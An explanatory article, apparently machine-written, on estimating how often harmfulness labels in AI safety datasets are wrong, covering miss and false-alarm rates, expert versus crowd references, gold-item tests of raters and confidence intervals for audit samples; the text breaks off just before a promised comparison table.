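# Estimating the error rate of harmfulness labels through audits and relabeling

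## Harmfulness labels and the ways they can be wrong

A harmfulness label is a recorded verdict, usually "harmful" or "safe", on a message sent to a chatbot (a prompt), on the chatbot's reply (a response), or on a whole conversation. AI developers collect thousands, and sometimes millions, of these labels to train and test their safety systems. Some of the labels are wrong. To estimate how many, auditors draw a sample of labeled items, obtain a more trusted verdict on each, and count the mismatches. The resulting error rate depends on which mismatches they count as errors and which total they divide by, and the choice of total alone can change the rate fortyfold.

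### Who produces the labels, and for what

Many labels come from paid contractors. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Surge to read short pieces of fiction and mark whether a character was injured in the last sentence. The contractors could answer "injurious", "non-injurious" or "Unsure". Developers also use specialists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

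Language models now do much of the labeling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million items, some labeled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models. The votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when harmless items are marked harmful or harmful items are missed), but the team still lists annotation noise among its problems. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, models from five companies voted and the majority verdict became the "ground truth". Human annotators who then judged a sample agreed with it 81.6% of the time on average. Calling the models' verdict ground truth doesn't establish whether the models or the annotators were right in the remaining 18.4% of cases.

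Developers mostly use the labels to train classifiers, smaller models that read prompts or responses and decide whether to block them. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe and infers the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common. It is never given the written policy, as OpenAI explains. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the classifier learns a different policy from the written one. Labels are also reused in new classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one trained on an older public dataset, WildGuardTrain, and keeps that dataset's safe and unsafe labels for prompts and responses unchanged. Developers also use labels to test classifiers, so a harmful response wrongly labeled safe counts as a success for every classifier that lets it through.

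An auditor needs to know what a label describes before judging whether it is wrong. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares prompt labels with two annotators' verdicts on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The prompt labels matched one annotator on 61% of the pairs and the other on 57%. They disagreed mostly because many malicious prompts had received safe responses. An auditor who checked the prompt labels against those verdicts would report an error rate of around 40%, but most of the errors counted would not be labeling mistakes.

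### The two-by-two table

In an invented dataset of 100,000 chatbot responses, labelers marked 2,400 harmful and 97,600 safe. These proportions are realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues had a test set of 100,033 excerpts with 2.4% labeled injurious. Every response in the invented dataset also has a reference label, which is the verdict that the audit treats as correct, whoever supplies it. According to these reference labels, 300 of the safe labels and 240 of the harmful labels are wrong.

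| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled harmful** | 2,160 | 240 (false alarms) | 2,400 |
| **Labeled safe** | 300 (missed harms) | 97,300 | 97,600 |
| **Total** | 2,460 | 97,540 | 100,000 |

A missed harm is a response labeled safe whose reference label is harmful, and a false alarm is the reverse. Of the 2,460 truly harmful responses, the labelers caught 2,160 and missed 300. Every commonly used rate is one of these cells, or a sum of them, divided by one of the totals.

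| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Share of all labels that are wrong | 540 / 100,000 | 0.54% |
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are truly harmful | 2,460 / 100,000 | 2.46% |
| Miss rate | Share of truly harmful items labeled safe | 300 / 2,460 | 12.2% |
| Error rate among safe labels | Share of items labeled safe that are truly harmful | 300 / 97,600 | 0.31% |
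| Error rate among harmful labels | Share of items labeled harmful that are truly safe | 240 / 2,400 | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of truly safe items labeled harmful | 240 / 97,540 | 0.25% |

The overall error rate is about half a percent, but the labelers missed roughly one in eight harmful responses. The overall rate is low because most of the dataset is safe responses with correct labels. A labeler who marked all 100,000 responses safe without reading any would have an overall error rate of 2.46% and a miss rate of 100%.

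The same thing happens with real data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on a toxicity classifier that judged 4,000 online comments and got 238 wrong, or 6%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 non-toxic ones (3%). *Beyond Accuracy* treats the nearly equal error counts as a sign that the model leans neither way, even though the test set held almost twelve times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones.

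Readers can also mistake the denominator of a reported error rate. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. It reports that the old and new labels agree on 72.5% of prompts, and that annotators judged "15.2% of prompts originally marked *Safe*" to be harmful and 12.3% of those originally marked harmful to be safe. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of all the prompts. If half the prompts had originally been labeled safe, the error rate among safe labels would be about 30%, twice the reported figure.

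An auditor can estimate the error rate among safe labels more easily than the miss rate. Rereading 1,000 randomly chosen responses labeled safe would turn up about three missed harms. The miss rate also requires an estimate of the total number of truly harmful responses, and for harms much rarer than these, even a large sample may contain no examples.

### Why a wrong safe label usually costs more

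Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of automatic content moderators, puts both kinds of mistake into one cost:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, π is the prevalence, and λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. The formula works equally well for labels. For the invented dataset, λ = 1 gives 0.24% + 0.30% = 0.54%, which is the overall error rate. Judging a dataset by its overall error rate therefore treats a missed harm as no worse than a false alarm. With λ = 10, the formula gives 0.24% + 3.00% = 3.24%, and missed harms make up 93% of the total.

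There are good reasons to set λ well above 1. A false alarm in the training data pushes a classifier toward blocking something harmless, while a missed harm pushes it toward passing what it is meant to stop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that a chatbot trained on unsafe conversations labeled safe may itself become harmful. Missed harms are also harder to find. In the invented dataset, one in ten items labeled harmful is mislabeled, compared with one in 325 items labeled safe. Once a system is in use, people complain about blocked requests, but someone who wanted a dangerous answer and got one has no reason to report it.

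According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in its tests. It kept a margin in which the system still blocks requests that are very likely benign. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity.

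Ziegler and colleagues made the same trade. They treated "Unsure" as injurious in training and set their filters so strictly that the filters rejected about a quarter of the harmless completions. In return, the filters missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious completions in the test set. The accuracy of that count depends on the contractors' labels. If the contractors had missed harm at the rate in the invented dataset, they would have labeled about 300 injurious completions safe, and any of those that the filters let through would have counted as correct.

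False alarms also matter, though. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a routing company said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. When harm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Of two models that Hu tested, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 10% of benign ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and raised false alarms on 19%. At a prevalence of 2.46%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally (λ = 1), the formula gives 0.11 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, so OLMo scores better even though it misses most of the harm. At λ = 10, Qwen scores better, with 0.20 against OLMo's 0.23. The right λ depends on the harm. It may be close to 1 for mild insults, but it is surely enormous for help with a biological weapon.

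### Slips, unsettled cases and disputes

The two-by-two table counts every mismatch as an error. In a real audit, a mismatch can occur because someone misapplied a clear rule, because the rule does not settle the case, or because people disagree about the rule itself, and only the first is clearly an error.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a slip from BeaverTails, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. A user asked how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replied that this cannot be done legally, and the recorded label was "unsafe". Labelers slip because they misunderstand the instructions, choose the wrong option by accident or judge the wrong part of the conversation. In another item from the same list of detected errors, an assistant supplied insults for French people on request and added that they are offensive, and the label was "safe". Whether that label is wrong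 depends on whether the policy counts insults supplied on request as unsafe.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found all three situations in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The raters had to judge only the chatbot's response, but some made the slip of marking harmless responses unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. This case is unsettled because the policy did not specify whether deflecting is good enough, although the expert labels count such deflections as safe. In another conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older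 raters tended to accept it. This looks more like a dispute, because writing a clearer rule would require choosing a side.

Labelers can disagree even when they are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of mental-health chatbots, attributes the disagreement among its experts to differing frameworks and norms.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for slips, a clearer policy for unsettled cases, and deliberation where values conflict. They admit that the last two are often hard to tell apart. For example, a rule that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but nobody can make it precise without deciding whose idea of brotherhood counts.

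Slips are somewhat easier to isolate, since labelers will often reject them on review. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether the second sentence followed from the first in 500 pairs, and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed. They still accepted 1,712 of the 1,933 reasons they had written. The study counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it, and counted disagreements that survived the review as legitimate variation. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these sentence pairs, so the share of rejected reasons can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary data. The test also can't catch a labeler who makes the same mistake again on review.

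Items whose correct label is unsettled can easily outnumber items mislabeled by accident. *DT-Guard* (2026) relabels an item "Borderline" whenever the votes on it split two to one, and 5.5% of its roughly 812,000 training items received that label. The Qwen team uses a similar class, "controversial", and its results suggest how far public datasets differ on such items. When the team counted controversial items as harmful, its largest classifier scored an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat. When it counted them as safe, the scores were 76.0 and 82.8. A label can therefore be correct by one benchmark's standard and wrong by the other's.

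The choice of reference matters just as much when comparing two annotators. The two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.6% of the 1,050 pairs, but the first marked 161 harmful and the second marked 103. So both marked the same 93 pairs harmful, only the first marked another 68, and only the second marked another 10. The second annotator has a miss rate of 42% against the first's verdicts, and the first has a miss rate of 10% against the second's.

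All 540 wrong labels in the invented dataset are slips. Suppose the dataset also had 200 responses labeled safe that the policy does not settle, and the auditors recorded them as missed harms. The miss rate would rise from 12.2% to 18.8% (500 of 2,660), even though the labelers had made no more mistakes. Auditors therefore do better to count unsettled cases separately and publish the rate both with and without them.

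## Setting the standard and testing raters with gold items

The invented dataset came with reference labels, but auditors of a real dataset have to get theirs from a written rule, experts, a majority of many raters, or adjudication. This choice can change the error rate so much that a published rate means little unless the auditors say which reference they used.

### Four kinds of reference

An audit against a written rule measures how closely the labelers followed a policy. Outsiders can check the result by reading the rule and the item themselves, but no rule settles every case.

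Expert verdicts show how the people responsible for a policy would apply it, including the parts they never wrote down. For technical harms, expert verdicts may be the only usable reference, since most people can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work.

A majority vote among raters measures what that group finds harmful, so the answer depends on who is in the group. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) point out in *DIASAFETY-CC* that raters from different cultures can give the same dialogues different safety labels.

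In adjudication, a more trusted judge rules only on the items where existing labels disagree. This limits the judge's work, but it leaves every shared mistake in place. Suppose a second labeler relabeled the whole invented dataset with the same 12.2% miss rate as the first. Both would miss about 37 of the 2,460 harmful responses if their errors were independent, or the same 300 if they had misread the instructions in the same way. In either case, the adjudicator would see none of the responses that both had missed.

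A dataset documented as "adjudicated" may not meet this standard. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that adjudication usually meant a majority vote among the original labelers. Only three datasets reported using a statistical model to combine the labels. They also warn against treating high agreement as proof of good labels, because people can reliably agree on a wrong answer.

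Auditors also choose how strict to be. For ambiguous items, Klie and colleagues suggest asking whether the existing label makes sense at all. An auditor who instead labels these items from scratch and counts every mismatch as an error will report a higher error rate from the same data.

### Allowing a third verdict

Auditors can keep unsettled cases separate by giving them a third verdict, "contested". Suppose they reread 1,000 of the responses labeled safe and find three harmful and two contested. The error rate among safe labels is 0.5% if they count the contested items as harmful, and 0.3% if they count them as safe or leave them out.

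A third verdict, "contested", can also hide errors. Each time an auditor marks a missed harm as contested instead of as an error, the lower of these rates falls. Auditors are most likely to do this with difficult items, where labelers also make the most mistakes. It is safer to decide in advance what makes an item contested.

One option is to let each rater answer "unsure". Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues did this in *DICES Dataset* for the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, which each rater judged on 16 safety questions. A rater's overall verdict was unsafe if any answer was "yes", and unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". Only about 6% of verdicts were unsure, even though the raters disagreed widely. An item that divides confident raters evenly may get no "unsure" votes, so auditors need a rule based on how the votes split to catch such items.

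### Google's comparison of experts and the crowd

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Google researchers, compared expert labels with a crowd's majority verdicts on the same DICES conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A trust-and-safety expert, one of the in-house staff who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, labeled the chatbot's last reply, and five more experts verified the label. The crowd was the dataset's 123 raters, all based in the United States and recruited to balance age groups and ethnicities. The study excluded 19 of them for signs of careless work, such as rating too fast or giving every conversation the same label, and used the majority verdict of the other 104.

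| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 105 | 161 | 266 |
| **Total** | 175 | 175 | 350 |

The experts and the crowd disagreed on 119 conversations, or 34%. With the experts as the reference, the crowd has a miss rate of 60% (105 of 175) and a false-alarm rate of 8%. With the crowd as the reference, the experts have a miss rate of 17% (14 of 84) and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Some of the gap comes from majority voting. Individual raters gave an unsafe verdict 33% of the time, but the majority verdict was unsafe in only 24% of conversations.

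The disagreement varied with the kind of harm. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between groups on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.20 overall, 0.40 for political affiliation and 0.31 for harmful content, but only 0.13 for breaches of company guidelines, such as promoting a brand. The experts and the crowd cited guideline breaches about equally often, but tended to cite them for different conversations.

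Experts cited bias over inherited attributes as a reason about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias over gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). The crowd more often cited harmful advice. Agreement was especially low, at 0.08, on conversations with gendered or sexist content. The crowd's votes varied relatively little across those conversations, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a consistent difference in view rather than confusion.

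The experts and raters could disagree without either group being careless, as individual cases show. One user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and wondered why the user wanted to know. The experts labeled this conversation unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 raters thought it was safe. The experts also labeled a cheerful Fourth of July exchange unsafe because it was about fireworks, which are regulated goods, although their legality varies by state.

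In another conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered "Great!" The experts labeled it unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. Across the whole dataset, though, demographic groups differed only slightly in how well they matched the experts, and most of those differences were within the margin of error.

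Wang and colleagues conclude that the crowd and the experts have different expertise, so a mismatch between them should not automatically count as the crowd's mistake. In their view, expert labels reflect knowledge of how to turn a company's policy into desired model behavior. Crowd raters know how people like themselves react to a remark, which a handful of experts can't be expected to know for every group. A company can also change its policy at any time, which can make a label "wrong" even if nobody's view of the conversation has changed. The dataset also contains no information about the backgrounds of the experts whose labels are treated as the truth.

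*A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024) argues against discarding data solely because it disagrees with experts. It proposes combining expert labels on policy questions with crowd labels on general or culture-specific ideas of safety. When the two conflict, the 2023 study recommends deciding case by case whether to collect more crowd ratings, have the experts recheck their label, or leave the item unresolved.

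### The case for expert gold

Most of this criticism is much weaker when the labels are supposed to follow a policy. If a developer wants to know whether its labelers applied its rules, a rater who departs from a rule out of sincere disagreement has still applied it wrongly. Wang and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues' distinction between labeling tasks that ask for people's opinions and tasks that ask them to apply a definition, and argue that safety labeling involves both. In the 2024 paper, they also concede that crowd raters probably know the finer points of a policy less well than the people who wrote it. The low agreement on company guidelines is consistent with this.

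A majority vote can also be an unreliable reference. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* collected new ratings for nine highly cited evaluation datasets, and in three of them the majority votes had zero reliability. An auditor who used such votes as the reference could get a different error rate with every new group of raters. Voting did little to improve reliability in those datasets, but in a smaller pilot, highly qualified raters improved it in every case. The DICES majority is probably much more stable because it comes from 104 people, while most projects use three to five.

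Some of the crowd's disagreement must also be error, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues found that raters in this dataset sometimes marked a harmless reply unsafe because of what the user had written. This mistake can't explain the main result because it produces false alarms, and most of the mismatches were conversations that the crowd rated safe and the experts did not.

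Expert verdicts are the better reference for auditing labels against a policy, while a well-chosen crowd is better for judging whether people find something offensive. Expert verdicts also need testing, which auditors can do by having two experts label the same items separately and publishing how often they agree. In DICES, one expert set each label and five others verified it, which is weaker evidence than six separate judgments because people may accept a verdict they would not have reached themselves.

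### How gold items work

Experts rarely have time to reread a whole audit sample, so ordinary raters reread most of it. To test how reliable these raters are, auditors mix in gold items, which already have a trusted verdict.

Auditors usually select gold items from the dataset itself, but random selection yields too few harmful ones. In the invented dataset, 100 random responses would include two or three harmful ones, and auditors would need about 2,400 to get 59. They therefore add extra harmful items, and for catastrophic harms they may have to write those items themselves. They also need safe items that look alarming, such as a polite refusal to help with a bomb, because a rater who reacts to keywords would pass a test in which every safe item looked harmless.

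Next, experts decide the verdicts before any rater sees the items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of annotators who choose how much effort to put in. It derives from the model that a golden question should have a highly certain answer and look like the annotators' normal work. In experiments with paid annotators, golden questions chosen this way revealed the annotators' behavior better than traditional attention checks.

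The auditors then mix the gold items into each rater's work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who labels 2,000 responses would get about 45 gold items.

Auditors have to score harmful and safe gold items separately, because an overall score can hide a high miss rate, as it can for a whole dataset. If 5 of 100 gold items are harmful, a rater who marks everything safe scores 95% while missing every harmful item. Auditors can retrain raters who do badly, return their work for relabeling or remove them from the project.

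Gold items also become less useful over time if the pool is small, because the same items keep coming up and workers start to recognize and flag them. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that continually adds items based on workers' responses and accuracy, and removes items that are old or too subjective.

Readers can judge a gold test only if they know how it was set up. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) lists three details to publish: how the researchers selected the gold items, how often the items appeared, and what score they required.

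### How many gold items a test needs

A rater with miss rate m catches all of n harmful gold items with probability

(1 − m)ⁿ

assuming that each item is a separate chance to slip. To find the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for m:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten items, m is 0.259, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 26%. If just five of the ten items are harmful, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 45%.

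Short tests let many poor raters through. Ziegler and colleagues used a ten-item entry test for their contractors. If passing requires a perfect score on ten harmful items, a rater who misses 20% of harmful items has an 11% chance of passing. The original labelers in the invented dataset, who miss 12.2%, would have a 27% chance.

To show with 95% confidence that a rater misses under 5% of harmful items, the auditor needs at least 59 harmful gold items, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05, and the rater has to catch all of them. Even a rater who misses only 2% of harmful items has just a 30% chance of doing so. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer, but it takes more items to support the same conclusion.

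| Misses allowed | Harmful gold items needed to show a miss rate under 5% | Chance that a rater with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

By the square-root rule, a rater would have to label 3,481 items to receive 59 gold items. If only half of the gold items were harmful, the rater would have to label nearly 14,000 to receive 59 harmful ones. Many raters in an audit will never label that many, but the auditor can pool their results. If ten raters each receive ten different harmful gold items and catch them all, their average miss rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. The audit's total depends on this average if the raters share the work equally, though the average could hide one bad rater among nine good ones.

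Safe gold items need a separate calculation because most audited items are safe. Labeling 59 out of 59 correctly shows only that a rater's false-alarm rate is under 5%. At a 5% rate, a rater who rereads 1,000 responses labeled safe would flag about 50 harmless ones along with the three missed harms. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.5%, a rater must label 598 safe gold items without a mistake. It may take less work to have an expert check everything the rater flags, or to correct the final estimate for the raters' measured mistakes.

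All of this assumes that raters take the same care however they are tested. Liu and colleagues instead assume that raters adjust their effort to their chance of earning a bonus. In their model, the gap between the company's result and the ideal one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 59 gold items to 590 would only shrink the gap to about a quarter of its size.

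### When gold items mislead

Raters may learn to spot the answer to a gold item without doing the task. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) caught workers doing this in tests at Microsoft that compare the quality of two videos. They invited back 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies and gave them four versions of the same gold items: the originals, a set with the two videos swapped, a set with random file names, and a set in which the worse video had the larger file. Fifteen of the 26 passed the first three versions and failed the fourth, apparently because they had been choosing the larger file.

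The old gold items did nothing to remove this bias. Naderi and Cutler asked workers to compare original videos with copies compressed so lightly that, in theory, nobody should see a difference. On a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), workers rated the copies −1.6 on average without a gold test. Workers who passed the old gold items gave an average of −1.9, even further from the correct answer of about zero. With new gold items whose file sizes did not reveal the answer, the average was −0.1. The researchers rejected 38.8% of submissions for failing the new items. They also put a second set of gold items in each session, used only to check submissions that had passed the first set, and participants passed the second set 97.5% of the time.

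In text, the telltale feature might be the length of a response, an odd item number, or the style of the public dataset that supplied the harmful examples. Auditors can look for such clues by copying Naderi and Cutler's method. They make a second version of the gold set in which the suspected clue points to the wrong answer, then check which raters' scores drop sharply.

Gold items are also likely to be easier than the real work, because auditors choose items with certain answers. Suppose that 80% of harmful responses are blatant and a rater misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and the rater misses half. The rater's true miss rate is 10.8%, but on a test of 59 blatant items, the rater has a 55% chance of catching them all and appearing to have a miss rate under 5%. In the Google study, the crowd's ratings tracked the experts' more closely on conversations coded as benign or extreme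 than on those in between, so a gold set built from the clearest cases would have made the crowd look better than it was. Auditors can guard against this by including subtle items that experts can settle under the written rule after discussion, and by reporting the scores on those items separately.

Gold verdicts can also be wrong. If 2 of 59 harmful gold items are actually safe, a perfect rater will appear to miss both, and the auditor can conclude only that the rater's miss rate is below about 10%. When auditors remove raters for failing gold items, a wrong or disputed verdict also changes which raters remain. If auditors had used the lynching-tree conversation as a gold item that every rater had to pass, they would have removed 56% of the White raters and 29% of the Black raters.

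When most raters fail a gold item, experts have good reason to check its verdict again, without being told which answer the raters preferred, and to drop the item only if the written rule does not support the verdict. In the Google study, dropping every such item automatically would have removed 105 of the 175 conversations that the experts labeled unsafe, and the crowd majority would have had a miss rate of zero on the remaining 70.

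## Drawing a random sample and computing the error rate

Once the standard is written and the raters have been tested, the auditors can draw a random sample and measure its error rate. They also need to estimate how far that rate could be from the whole dataset's, a step that published audits often skip.

### The basic audit

The auditors number every item and have a computer pick some at random without repeats, so that each item has the same chance of selection. They can't just use the first 1,000 items or the ones that a model flags as suspicious. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) warns that software for detecting likely errors can yield a biased sample, and recommends random sampling for estimating the error rate. Items that are hard to judge have to stay in the sample, because swapping them for easier ones would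 lower the measured rate.

Suppose the auditors of some large dataset read 1,000 items and find 60 wrong labels. The estimated error rate, p, is 60/1,000, or 6%. A different 1,000 items would have given a slightly different count, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000) = 0.0075

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 0.75, or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5% to 7.5%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated this audit with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

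The margin of error depends on how many items the auditors read, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Auditing a fixed percentage therefore gives less precise estimates for smaller datasets. *Aegis2.0* (2025) split its safety dataset into 11 chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 items and audited 10–15% of each. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the margin would be about 4 percentage points for a 10% audit of the smallest chunk and about 2 for a 15% audit of the largest.

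The formula also assumes that the auditors draw items one at a time. They may find it quicker to read whole conversations, but labels within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, 200 conversations with five responses each carry no more information than 200 single responses, and the margin grows from 1.5 points to 3.3. Statisticians can adjust the interval for such clusters, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations of language-model tests that even adjusted intervals had the wrong coverage when data were scarce.

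### Small counts and exact intervals

The 1.96 rule assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. This works when a sample contains 60 errors but not when it contains three, which is about the number expected in 1,000 safe labels from the invented dataset. With three errors, the formula gives 0.3% ± 0.34 points, so the interval starts below zero. With no errors, it gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n for a sample of n labels (the "rule of three").

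The interval also misses the true rate too often. At the invented dataset's true rate of 0.31%, about 19% of samples of 1,000 would give a "95%" interval that misses it. Nearly all of these samples contain one error or none, so the auditors would conclude that the labels are better than they are. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calculated that with 20 items, the normal interval covers the true rate only 85% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage of 92.5% even with 100 items.

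The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, doesn't use the bell curve. It keeps every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For three errors in 1,000 items, its two ends solve these equations:

P(3 or fewer errors, if the true rate is the upper end) = 2.5%

P(3 or more errors, if the true rate is the lower end) = 2.5%

A computer finds the two rates by trial and error, and here they are 0.06% and 0.87%. The interval extends much further above the estimate of 0.3% than below it, because a dataset with an error rate of 0.8% can still produce a sample with only three errors. For 60 errors in 1,000, the exact interval is 4.6% to 7.7%, close to the one worked out by hand.

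The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. With 20 items, its average coverage is 97.7%, while the Wilson interval, an approximation that also allows for lopsidedness, averages 95.3%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for this reason, while Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend the exact interval because it is more cautious. The exact interval seems the better choice for missed harms, since an interval whose upper end is too low could lead a developer to trust bad labels. The free Python library SciPy computes both the exact and Wilson intervals.

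### Correcting for a finite dataset

The more of a dataset the auditors read, the less remains uncertain, and if they read all of it, there is no sampling error left. To account for this, they multiply the standard error by

√(1 − n/N)

where n is the number of items in the sample and N is the number in the dataset. For 1,000 of 100,000 responses, the factor is 0.995, which makes no practical difference. For 1,000 of the 2,400 responses labeled harmful, it is 0.76, so the margin shrinks by about a quarter.

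A common rule of thumb is to ignore the finite population correction when the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues point out that audits of small batches often sample more than that. For those audits, they compute the exact interval from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each error count when each item can appear in the sample only once.

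The correction is valid only for questions about this dataset. A developer who wants to predict how many errors the same labelers will make in their next 100,000 labels should use the uncorrected margin of error, because the labels already collected are only a sample of the labelers' work.

### Sampling each label separately

A simple random sample contains very few examples of the rarer label. Among 1,000 responses from the invented dataset, about 24 would be labeled harmful, and two or three of those would be false alarms. If the auditors found two false alarms, the exact interval for the error rate among harmful labels would run from 1% to 27%.

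Error rates can differ widely between labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a standard test set with 16 categories. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate was 1.5% for documents labeled as résumés and 31% for those labeled as letters.

Auditors can instead treat each label as a stratum, a group that they sample separately. Suppose they read 500 responses labeled harmful and 2,000 labeled safe, and find about as many errors as the true rates predict:

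| Stratum | Responses in dataset | Responses read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled harmful** | 2,400 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 240 |
| **Labeled safe** | 97,600 | 2,000 | 6 | 0.30% | 293 |

Dividing all 56 errors by all 2,500 responses would give an error rate of 2.2%, four times too high, because harmful labels make up 20% of the sample but only 2.4% of the dataset. To get the overall rate, the auditors weight each stratum by its real size:

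(2,400 × 0.10 + 97,600 × 0.003)/100,000 = 0.53%

The miss rate needs both strata too. If 10% of the harmful labels are false alarms, the other 2,160 are correct, so the labelers caught an estimated 2,160 harmful responses and missed 293:

293/(2,160 + 293) = 11.9%

Both estimates are close to the true values of 0.54% and 12.2%, but the estimated miss rate is very uncertain. For six errors in 2,000, the exact interval is 0.11% to 0.65%, or between 107 and 636 missed harms in the dataset. With the number caught held at 2,160, the miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 23%. The uncertainty in the harmful stratum matters much less. Its error rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 13%, but with the number missed held at 293, the miss rate varies only from 11.7% to 12.3%.

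Webber derives a formula that shows why. He studied searches for legal documents, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall and has the same variance (the square of the standard error). With C for the estimated number of harmful responses caught and M for the number missed, the formula is

Var(miss rate) = (C² × Var(M) + M² × Var(C))/(C + M)⁴

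The first term, which comes from the safe stratum, contributes 99.9% of the variance in this example, for two reasons. First, each error in the safe sample represents about 49 responses in the dataset, compared with about five for each error in the harmful sample, so M is much less certain than C. Second, the formula multiplies the variance of M by C², which is over 50 times as large as M². One more missed harm in the sample would raise the estimated miss rate from 11.9% to 13.7%, while one more false alarm would raise it by only 0.02 points.

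The best way to split the reading therefore depends on which rate matters more. The table compares three ways to read 2,500 responses, using the invented dataset's true rates, the finite correction and the normal approximation:

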